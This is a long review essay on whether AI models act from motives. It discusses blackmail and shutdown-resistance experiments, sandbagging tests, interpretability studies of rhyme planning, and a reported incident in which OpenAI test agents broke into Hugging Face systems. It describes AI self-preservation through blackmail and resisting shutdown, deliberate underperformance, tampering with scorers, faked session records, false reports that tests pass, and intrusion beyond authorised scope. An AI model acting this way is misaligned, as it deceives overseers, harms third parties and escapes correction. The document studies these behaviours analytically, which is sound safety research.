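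In a further experiment, researchers instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It wrote that the situation was real in 107 of 500 runs, and blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of those. It wrote that it was in an evaluation in 324 runs, and blackmailed him in 6.5% of those. If the model had merely been playing along with an obvious test, one would expect more blackmail in the runs it labelled as evaluations. However, the model, not the researchers, determined which runs counted as real, so whatever led it towards caution in a given run could have produced both the statement that it was in an evaluation and a harmless email. Anthropic also warns that what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its output.

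The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make harmful behaviour by two Claude models more likely, and they closed off alternatives, for instance by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind. They acknowledge that putting so many important facts side by side may have encouraged models to use them all. A serious rival explanation is therefore that the models were continuing a familiar story. The four main conditions vary whether Alex has a motive, but not whether blackmail would work. A further experiment could keep the affair, the threat and the deadline, but add that Kyle no longer has any say over the replacement. A system that used blackmail as a means of staying in operation should then drop it, while one that was continuing a thriller might well use the affair anyway.

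### Clearer instructions about shutting down

The research group Palisade reported in 2025 that some models interfered with attempts to shut them down. The models were working through a series of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from the same year, re-examined this behaviour in a similar environment, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each version of the environment had 1,000 runs, and a run counted as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem.

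When nobody had mentioned a shutdown in advance, Gemini complied in 7% of runs. It complied in 84% when the user's first message said that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it, and in every run when the message added that this instruction took precedence over all others. It still complied every time when Google DeepMind added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run. Some of Gemini's earlier failures were probably misunderstandings, since it sometimes did nothing, taking this to be the way to accept a shutdown. In 89% of the failures that remained after the first warning, its written reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

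A thousand runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and Google DeepMind does not claim that its wording would work everywhere. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, Palisade's own follow-up, tried increasingly firm instructions, the firmest of which gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted.

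Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour in this environment better than a survival drive does. That seems right, but the ambiguity explains only why the models prioritised the maths. A clerk who misunderstands his orders and locks the cleaners out so that he can finish a report still intends to finish it. Google DeepMind also ran a version with the original, less clear instructions in which the shutdown came only after the model had submitted its answers. This is close to the test that Ward and colleagues proposed, because finishing the task is now guaranteed. All three models complied every time. The results therefore support the claim that the models avoided shutdown to finish the task rather than to survive.

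*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) also links the behaviour to unfinished work. In more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where operators put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Neither a wish to survive nor careful reasoning about priorities would predict this difference.

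A commenter on Google DeepMind's study objected that it had missed the worrying part. He argued that staying in operation is useful for almost any goal, so a system that reasons well about its task will often find a reason to avoid shutdown, and an explicit instruction may outweigh that reasoning without removing it. One of the investigators replied that he saw evidence that the models noticed shutdown would prevent their particular task, but not that training had given them a general tendency to preserve themselves. The commenter answered that the first of these was what had worried him all along. They seem to agree about what the models did, and both describe it as taking steps towards a goal.

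Unclear instructions explain less of Anthropic's results. An instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, and an instruction not to disclose confidential information reduced leaks from 96% to 75%. The prompt did not specify whether these prohibitions outranked the assigned goal, but a person told to serve American interests and never to exploit anyone's private life would normally understand that the prohibition came first.

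*AI Self Preservation Is Probably Due to Instruction*, an informal later study, reran Anthropic's scenarios on five newer models, with only ten runs of each combination of model, scenario and goal. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never produced the harmful behaviour. Gemini 3.0 Pro produced it most often, and treated the scenarios as puzzles in its written reasoning. Warnings and threats had little effect. Explicitly ranking the goals reduced the harmful behaviour, and more specific rankings reduced it further. But the strictest ranking also told models not to rationalise, so it did more than clarify which goal took priority. Claude Opus 4.5 usually wrote that it was in an evaluation, and it may have learned about these scenarios from the publicity around them, so its results are weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

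In the rerun, the experimenters also told models that they were being evaluated and made them acknowledge it. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly. This is a better test than Anthropic's comparison of runs that the model itself had labelled as real or as a test, because the experimenters controlled what the models were told. Although the two experiments used different models, the small effect suggests that Anthropic's gap between 55.1% and 6.5% was not mainly due to the model's view of whether the scenario was real.

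### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp*, which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published in July 2025, compares studies of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. By 1978 many researchers expected a breakthrough. Then Herb Terrace, initially an enthusiast, recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. The owner of a horse called Clever Hans had also unknowingly cued it to stop tapping its hoof at the right answer. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking for an orange, in no grammatical order.

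The paper finds four of the same faults in research on scheming. The first is reliance on anecdote. People often cite the test in which GPT-4 misled a freelance worker about a CAPTCHA, but leave out that a researcher had suggested the freelance site and browsed the web for the model. The second is a lack of controls. In one study, models told to answer questions wrongly did worse than models told to answer correctly, which may show only that models follow instructions. A study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, although they might just have been bad moves.

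The third charge is weak theory. Researchers have not agreed on what would count as scheming, and an alarming cover story can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, might waver between them just as models waver between finishing a task and shutting down, but nobody would call the dessert case a threat to humanity. The fourth charge is unjustified mental vocabulary. One study found that models could pick out transcripts of evaluations, and concluded that they often "know" when they are being evaluated. By that reasoning, a program that sorts indoor from outdoor photographs would know whether its own computer was indoors.

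The paper acknowledges that these charges do not fit every study equally, and some do not apply to Anthropic's, which reported rates over 100 runs and included a condition with no motive. The third charge is the serious one, because the scenario left models so few alternatives that the rates are weak evidence of what they would do in ordinary use. Anthropic concedes this, and says that it was looking for early warnings and had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. An earlier study of a simulated insider trader also described its result as an "existence proof" and made no claim about how often such behaviour would occur.

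*Lessons from a Chimp* answers this defence with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out. One wrong call could be cheating or a mistake, so even someone interested only in the worst case has to know whether he does it repeatedly. The paper accepts another defence, that models improve so fast that a study with every possible control might appear too late to be useful. It is less persuasive when it says that mere instruction-following should not be called scheming. An accountant who hides a loss from the auditors because his employer told him to maximise profits is both following an instruction and scheming.

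The comparison with apes leaves open whether the models had purposes. Terrace's simpler explanation, that Nim made signs until he got the orange, denies that Nim used grammar but still has him signing in order to get an orange. Similarly, if a critic shows that a model was not trying to survive, it is still quite possible that the model was trying to finish its task. Experiments on models also have an advantage that is missing from the analogy. An experimenter can run the same prompt a hundred times with one sentence altered, whereas Terrace could not return Nim to exactly the same state and change one word of what the trainer did.

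### Does the test create the blackmailer?

Costa (2026) argues in *The Ghost in the Grammar* that researchers anthropomorphise the model in these experiments before they interpret any results. Anthropic gave the model a name, a job and a mission, and told it that somebody was about to end its existence. In human writing, characters with a name and an identity usually try to preserve themselves, so a model trained on that writing will probably write about self-preservation when prompted to continue as such a character. On this account, the researchers find a motive in the output that they had written into the prompt.

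Costa explains the blackmail by what she calls coherence, which is how well each new piece of text fits the text before it, given the patterns the model learned in training. The emails are full of betrayal. Kyle breaks his own rule against private messages at work, the company abandons its commitment to American interests, and colleagues question Kyle's character. A message in which Alex betrays its employer fits this story well. Costa would therefore replace "the model blackmails in 96% of cases" with a statement of how probable a particular continuation is, given a particular narrative. Drawing on Nietzsche, she holds that grammar misleads us into adding a doer to every deed, as when people treat lightning as the cause of the flash.

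Costa offers a similar account of Claudius, the shopkeeping model that promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer. Its prompt made it the owner of a business with an address, but its suppliers were really staff of the company running the test. In her view, the promise fitted a setting that already mixed fact and fiction. Costa also notes that the abstract of a 2025 report by Apollo Research and OpenAI describes the behaviour under study as intentional, but the report later says that the definition does not rely on intent.

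In Anthropic's control, which removed the threat and the conflict, the blackmail disappeared even though the character and the affair were still there, so the assigned identity was not enough to produce it. Costa can explain this, because blackmail no longer fits the story without them. Her account and the functional one both predict the result.

Costa has a harder time explaining the differences between models. She writes that most of them blackmailed in more than 80% of runs, but only five of the sixteen did. Given the same emails, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96% of runs and Qwen3-235B in 9%. Removing the goal conflict almost completely stopped GPT-4.1 from blackmailing but hardly affected Claude Opus 4. The narrative cannot explain why models respond to it so differently. Costa can appeal to training, which she says deforms the range of likely continuations, but then the tests are measuring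 something about the models. The maths experiments are also hard for her to explain, because models resisted shutdown while the task was unfinished even though there was no affair or treacherous executive.

Coherence, as it stands, is also too flexible an explanation, because if Alex had calmly accepted its replacement, that could also have been the most coherent continuation. Costa's account would be a serious alternative if it predicted results in advance, for example that the blackmail would continue even when it could no longer save Alex. Her criticism of the experiment's design is stronger, because assigning a model an identity and then threatening the model cannot show that it would protect itself without an assigned identity.

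### Changing one motive at a time

Since then, some researchers have designed experiments to tell possible motives apart. In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (March 2026), Gerson and Aditya recommended making the user's wishes clear, avoiding any hint at the bad behaviour, and using situations that could really occur. They applied this to sandbagging, the researchers' word for deliberately performing below one's ability. After DeepSeek R1 read in a document that models scoring above 50% on an arithmetic test would not be deployed, it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs.

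This looked like an attempt to secure deployment. But in its written reasoning, R1 often quoted a sentence saying that the testers wanted to find out whether it could be deployed, and took this to mean that they wanted a low score. When Gerson and Aditya removed the sentence and marked the consequences as information not meant for models, R1's rate fell to between 4% and 7%, close to its ordinary error rate. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to zero. Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion about the user's wishes fully explains the low scores. That may be slightly too strong, because the new wording also told the models to disregard the consequences, and a model that was trying to secure deployment might have obeyed.

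In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. According to an internal file, the company's main client used its product to spy on an ethnic minority. The model disclosed this in the email in 65% of runs. When they replaced the surveillance with mundane content, it never made such a disclosure. Removing only the ethical content reduced the rate to 35%, and removing several possible motives together reduced it to about 3%. In its explanations, the model cited many motives at once, and the one it cited most often was not the one with the largest effect. This is a good reason not to settle questions about a model's motives by reading its own explanations, as Anthropic partly did.

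They also varied the recipient. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, but in only 29% of those to a reporter, 23% of those to a regulator and 11% of those to landlords. A system intent on stopping the abuse should have told the regulator more often. Aditya and Gerson infer that disclosure depended on the recipient's financial stake. But people routinely report risks to boards and rarely to landlords. A model that had only learned what such emails usually contain might therefore show much the same pattern, so even a careful series of changes can fail to rule out imitation of familiar text.

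*Model Incrimination* (2026) extends this approach to six environments. It uses a model's written reasoning to form hypotheses, tests them by changing the environment, and relies on agreement between independent experiments because nobody can check the true motive directly. It concludes that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it tends to choose actions that take less effort. That explanation would also fit a coding agent that reports success without finishing the repair. A shortcut is a deception only if the model also believes it is going against the user's wishes, which proved much harder to determine. The investigators found no good evidence that Kimi K2 Thinking believed this, but confounding factors limited their confidence that it did not.

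## Evidence from inside the models

Two coding agents with identical logs could falsely print "All tests pass" for different reasons, one to end the session and the other from habit. An experimenter can try to tell them apart by changing the rules, but Aditya and Gerson's emails to investors showed that even a careful series of changes can fail to rule out imitation.

Anyone with a model's weights can also record every number it computes to produce its next word. No neuroscientist can record a brain's activity that completely. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, quote a remark by Goldstein and Levinstein that behavioural evidence about language models is more limited than about humans, but that "we have perfect internal access" to the models. However, this access is perfect only for the numbers, and researchers still have to work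 out what they represent.

Asking a model about its internal processes is not a reliable way to learn about them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Models may not always be this bad at reporting on themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found that models could sometimes notice and identify a concept when experimenters inserted its representation into their internal state. But the experimenters could recognise a correct report only because they knew which concept they had inserted.

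### Williams's five properties

Some researchers define "intention" as an internal state. *Intention Collapse* (2026) uses the word for a model's whole internal state before it produces any text. Every model has such a state, including one that acts from habit, so this definition cannot distinguish the two coding agents.

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, sets a higher standard. His preprint *Intention-like representations in language models?* examines whether the internal states researchers have found in language models have five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. He explains these properties in an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*#26 Iwan Williams*).

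1. Directive function: a belief that there is beer in the fridge should change to fit the fridge, but an intention to put beer there should lead to a change in the fridge.
2. Distance in time: people can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
3. Abstraction: someone can intend to get a well-paid job without having a particular job in mind.
4. Commitment: as on Bratman's account, an intention settles a choice and resists reconsideration.
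5. Planning: again following Bratman, an intention calls for means and rules out conflicting intentions.

Williams does not present the list as an agreed definition, and he thinks a state can resemble an intention in some respects but not others.

One of his two candidates comes from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023). If a prompt lists pairs such as "rich, poor" and "young, old" and then gives the word "up", a model usually answers "down". Todd and colleagues found that a few of the model's components carry a compact representation of the task, which they call a function vector. When they inserted this vector while the model was processing an unrelated prompt, the model performed the task there too. For example, with the vector for opposites inserted, the model responds to "common" with "rare".

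A function vector specifies a task and leaves the particular word open, but it can still depend on the format of the question. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that vectors for the same concept had almost nothing in common when one was extracted from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. A state can therefore cause the right behaviour without representing the task in general.

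### The rhyme experiment

Williams's other candidate comes from an experiment on poetry. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most probable piece of text at each step, the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have improvised, looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it might have picked the rhyme before starting the line and written towards it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers expected improvisation.

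A single artificial neuron typically serves several unrelated functions, which makes the model hard to read. The researchers therefore first trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million units called features. Few features are active at any one time, and each often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a word or a sentiment. The researchers labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activated it.

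They then traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit". An important group was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "it" at the end of the first line had activated features for rhyming sounds, which in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

This was only a hypothesis about the original model, because the researchers had done the tracing in the substitute. To test it, they changed the original model's internal state at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", found in another poem, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", although this did not rhyme. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green" had an effect only at the line break, not at the other positions they tried.

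The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit, and suppressing them changed the wording to suit "habit". The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

The results are strong evidence that the model did not purely improvise this couplet, but they do not show how often it plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the substitute model missed them or because the original model had not planned. They also report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from these successes.

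### How far the rhyme state resembles an intention

| Property | Evidence from the poems | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Changing the state changes the line | Training may have preserved the state for another reason |
| Distance in time | The state is present before the line begins | It reaches only one line ahead |
| Abstraction | One injection of "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare" | A rhyme word is still a very specific goal |
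| Commitment | The state influences the whole line | States for rival words are active at the same time |
| Planning | Rhyme features activate suitable words, and the planned word shapes the words before it | Rival words do not fully exclude one another |

In the abstract of his paper, on the PhilPeople page *Iwan Williams*, Williams describes the result as "mixed". He finds the evidence for distance in time, abstraction and planning fairly strong. He has doubts about directive function, which depends on what the state is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping explains why evolution preserved hearts. In pre-training, a model predicts text that somebody else wrote, so a state for the coming rhyme may have survived because it improved those predictions. It may direct the model's own writing only as a side effect. This doubt is weaker when developers have also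 trained a model on its own output.

The evidence is weakest on commitment. An intention is supposed to settle the choice between "rabbit" and "habit", but both were active at the line break, and Williams thinks both influenced the words that followed. He connects this with random sampling, since the model can end the line differently on another run. But Lindsey and colleagues had the model take the most probable text at every step and both words were still active, so their both being active does not depend on sampling.

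Friedman and Duede reply that people who have settled on a plan often keep a Plan B in mind and let it affect how they carry out Plan A. A woman committed to driving to work may leave early so that she can catch the train if her car won't start. If "habit" was a fallback of this kind, its influence on the line would be compatible with a commitment to "rabbit". The experiment does not show whether "habit" was a fallback or a competing candidate that the model happened not to choose.

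When "green" was injected, the model finished the line with that word even though the couplet no longer rhymed. Someone who had chosen "rabbit" for the rhyme and then found herself heading for "green" would probably notice the problem and reconsider. Anthropic presents the model's behavior as flexibility, but it may also mean that the state for the final word directs the line whether or not that word rhymes. It is also possible that the injection was too strong for the model to correct.

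### Tests on other models

*What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which a model represents a rhyme in advance, from backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words leading up to the rhyme. The paper reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

Other studies find clear signs of planning only in larger models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes, which are small programs trained to predict a fact from a model's internal states. If a model selects a rhyme at the line break, a probe should predict the rhyme better from the model's state there than from its states later in the line. Within the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model clearly showed this pattern.

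*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that changing the rhyme features altered the rhyme in models with 8 billion to 14 billion parameters. The researchers then removed the last word of each line and had the models supply it again. If the models had written towards the new rhyme, the altered lines should have made that rhyme more likely. But when steered towards the new rhyme, the models produced it about as often after the original lines as after the altered ones. Without steering, they still ended the altered lines with the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time. So these models seem to have picked a rhyme in advance but, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, not adapted the rest of the line to it.

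Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four open models with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion parameters. He first gave them poems that broke off just before the rhyme. Injecting a feature for a different rhyme worked only at or next to the end of the prompt, where the model was about to produce the word. In the most successful case, this raised the probability of the injected word from about one in a million to 85%. The same injection at the line break had no noticeable effect.

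Jacopin then had the models write the whole line. When he injected a word at the line break, the line began with that word in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change. He also replaced the model's entire internal state at the line break with its state from an almost identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he replaced nothing.

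These results suggest that the small models improvise. Jacopin describes them as a boundary condition rather than a refutation of Anthropic's finding, because his models were far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and his search for features that promote particular words might have missed a plan stored in another form. Replacing the entire state avoids this second problem, so it is his strongest evidence. But the model could still use the earlier lines of the poem, so the test does not rule out a plan stored somewhere other than the line break.

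### Why interpretation still needs behaviour

A probe can succeed for the wrong reason. One trained to recognise when the coding agent is about to end its session might instead be detecting that the log is long. Friedman and Duede describe a similar problem with probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented a sentence as true. Some of these probes had been trained on affirmative sentences and failed on negated ones. Even a probe that detects the right thing does not show that the model uses that information. Similarly, a doctor may be able to recognise an illness from a patient's fingernails, though the nails do not cause the other symptoms.

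Interventions can test whether a model uses a state, but a large effect can mislead. Jacopin's injections at the line break almost always changed the next word but revealed no plan for the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues had to activate features for synonyms at six times their natural strength before the model gave synonyms instead of opposites. At such strengths, a state may have effects it never has in normal operation. Suppressing a state the model has produced by itself usually gives better evidence of that state's normal role. But Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by forcing them to negative values, which is not the same as removing them.

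Friedman and Duede's main argument is more general. Investigators usually list what a belief, desire or intention does, search for an internal state that does those things, and name it accordingly. But different mental states can do many of the same things. A barrister who accepts for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent will argue much as she would if she believed it. To find out whether she believes it, we have to see what she says and does outside the courtroom, or when the stakes change. A probe that works on one kind of prompt cannot distinguish such states.

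The coding agent presents the same difficulty. A state that represents the end of the session might be an aim or a prediction that the session is about to end. Either could be present just before "All tests pass", and the label "end of session" would fit both. The philosopher Ward (2026), who is not the Ward of the formal definitions, argues that directive representations help to explain how a system achieves a particular outcome when conditions vary. To find out whether a state plays this role, investigators have to vary the conditions and observe what the system does.

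Friedman and Duede go further and propose that researchers can answer many of the most important practical questions by observing models in a wide range of settings, without deciding whether they have mental states. Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, they say that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. This is a good reason to start with behaviour but not to study only behaviour, because the two agents with identical logs might behave differently in an untested situation, and a difference inside them could be the only warning.

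Arghal and colleagues note that there is no established method for attributing goals to AI agents. In their grid experiment, they examined both the model's behaviour and its internal representations. Investigators doing a similar study of the coding agent would look for an internal state that precedes the false report, suppress that state, and see whether the report disappears. They would then repeat the test in which only a report of failure closes the session. If the state represents the aim of ending the session, it should now promote the report of failure.

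## Incident reports that assign motives to AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do this or set up the situation to see whether they would. The incident started a dispute over how to describe what the agents did. Investigators also had to infer the agents' motives from records, much as someone with only the coding agent's logs would have to infer why it printed "All tests pass".

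OpenAI gave three outside investigators access to its records for six days. Two were from METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI agents, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), mostly covers the week from 7 to 13 July. That week, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

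OpenAI had given each agent a task from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. An agent proves it has succeeded by submitting a "flag", a piece of data it can normally get only by breaking in. Some tasks are impossible because the specified weakness does not let anyone in. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers.

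### How the investigators inferred the motive

The obvious explanation was that the agents were stealing answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. OpenAI still gave much the same account in its technical report of 26 August, writing that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR published its findings the same day, and its investigators had not seen OpenAI's report.

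Their best evidence against the obvious explanation, that the agents only wanted the flags, is that the agents avoided flags they already knew how to calculate. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and inferred that the scorer would read the record of each session and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They called an agent that had seen its calculated flag "poisoned", and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

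The agents were mistaken, because OpenAI did not check how they had obtained the flag, and they could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. Someone who knew only the real scoring rules would find their interest in the scorer pointless. It makes sense as a means to an end only given what the agents apparently believed, which is why Ward and colleagues define intention by the agent's own view of what its actions lead to.

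The agents' activity before the attack supports the same interpretation. From the evening of 9 July, most activity on the board went into three projects: replacing the software they had to break into with an easier version, altering their session records, and interfering with the scoring. If any of these had worked, an agent could have made an illegitimate pass look legitimate. The attack grew out of this work, as agents looked for records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked.

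The investigators also had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, and each could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
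| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the scorer as the primary motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. But an agent might want the record of another attempt either to copy the solution or to see how it was scored, and Wijk and colleagues think the two motives were often hard to separate. They did not have time to inspect the labels in detail. The sample also leaves out the agents that started the attack some hours earlier. Interest in Hugging Face began with an agent that had found a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test and thought it might contain something useful. The case for the scorer as the main motive therefore depends more on what the agents already had, and on their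 earlier projects, than on the 60% figure.

### Reasoning traces as evidence of motive

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included reasoning traces, the text a model writes to itself before it acts. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Fortune had suggested in July that the agents might not have considered their work cheating, a question that their actions alone left open.

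Claude 3.5 Haiku and Kimi K2.5 both gave unreliable accounts of their own behaviour, which is a good reason to distrust such text. However, the agents in July wrote their reasoning before they acted, and their actions often followed from it. One agent considered emailing the owner of a restricted dataset, noted that this might count as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and asked the board for consent. Another agent objected, and the first apparently dropped the idea. A third agent decided that the uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and stayed out of the attack. The model reads its own trace as it continues, so a trace that is wrong about the causes of an agent's earlier behaviour can still influence what the agent does later.

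In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents faked entries about what they had done, although all the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The fakes were aimed at the scorer, and the agents only rarely wrote about deceiving people. A search for agents that manipulated their own reasoning found none, and one agent wrote that its thoughts were perhaps not logged. This makes it less likely that agents deliberately distorted their reasoning traces, but it does not rule out honest error, or reasoning that training has shaped to sound purposeful.

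Many traces were also vague about the purpose of the attack. A leading coordinator wrote that other agents' logs might contain "novel exploration" even if every attempt had failed. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting to share. A label such as "wanted information about the scorer" can make the purpose sound more definite than it was.

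The investigators could read only a small part of the material themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of words or parts of words. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent attached an innocent description to a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule this out. In a thread archived by The Code, one investigator judged that they nevertheless had a pretty good overall understanding of some important topics. The examples given were how the agents thought about helping one another, whether they knew their behaviour was unwanted, and how they reasoned about deception;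 they did not include the reason for the attack.

### The finding in functional terms

The finding can be restated without "motivated", which is a word for people. The agents treated information about the scorer as a step towards passing, this helped lead them to attack Hugging Face, and they would have done something else if the attack had been useless for that purpose. In both reports, passing was the agents' ultimate goal, but the reports differ on the intermediate step.

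Some of what happened supports the restated claim. One agent stopped trying to get its own code into the scorer because the attack looked more promising. Another, which coordinated much of the work on the board, hoped Hugging Face might host the software the agents had to break into. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, but its transcript ends soon after, so it may just have used up its budget.

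OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This would be expected if agents turned to the board when legitimate methods failed. But agents may also spend longer on tasks they cannot solve, and OpenAI found that agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board, so some of the difference may exist only because they had more time to find it.

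The phrase "stealing answers" is also ambiguous. An answer could be the flag, which the agents already had, or a worked solution that exploits the specified weakness. Their continued search shows that they were not after the flag alone. It is weaker evidence about whether they wanted worked solutions, although many agents were confident that none existed for their task. One way to separate the motives would be to tell the agents, truthfully, that only the flag counts. If they wanted to get past the check they imagined, they would probably submit the flag and leave Hugging Face alone, whereas if they were exploring whatever they could reach, they would probably carry on. Nobody ran this test during the investigation, and OpenAI has since deactivated the main model and says that even its own researchers cannot use it.

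It is also hard to assign one motive to 700 agents. Of the 533 active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some may have joined largely because others had, and some did things that could only reduce their own chance of passing. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its session early so that the rest could learn about the scorer. It believed it was already poisoned and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

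Wijk and colleagues call this altruism. The records show that agents helped others at some disadvantage to themselves, but "altruism" also implies that they did it for the others' sake. OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents, so it may have treated requests on the board as instructions. The investigators mention this possibility, but it was outside the scope of their investigation.

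### What the motive changes about the remedy

If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI could keep published solutions out of their reach. This would not have helped much if they wanted to get past the scorer, since they could already calculate the flags. OpenAI would then do better to remove the impossible tasks, or to let agents report an impossible task without losing marks. Explaining the scoring might also have prevented the attack, but the agents would probably have submitted their calculated flags and ruined the test.

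OpenAI puts more weight on habits that the models learned in training. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to copy it and was rewarded. OpenAI also found that agents probed systems outside their task increasingly often during part of the main model's training. A general habit like this could have led them to look for both solutions and information about the scorer, so finding out which they wanted would not identify the underlying problem. The remedy would be to stop rewarding such behaviour, which OpenAI plans to do. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes address its causes. METR's own investigation did not cover these questions.

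Stronger isolation and automatic monitoring of reasoning traces should help whatever the motive was. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result does not show which of them caused the drop or what the agents' motive was.

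### Nearly 700 cases from users

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, looked for scheming by AI systems in ordinary use. According to a summary of its March 2026 report by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, researchers analysed more than 180,000 transcripts from the social network X and identified nearly 700 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The last month had 4.9 times as many incidents as the first.

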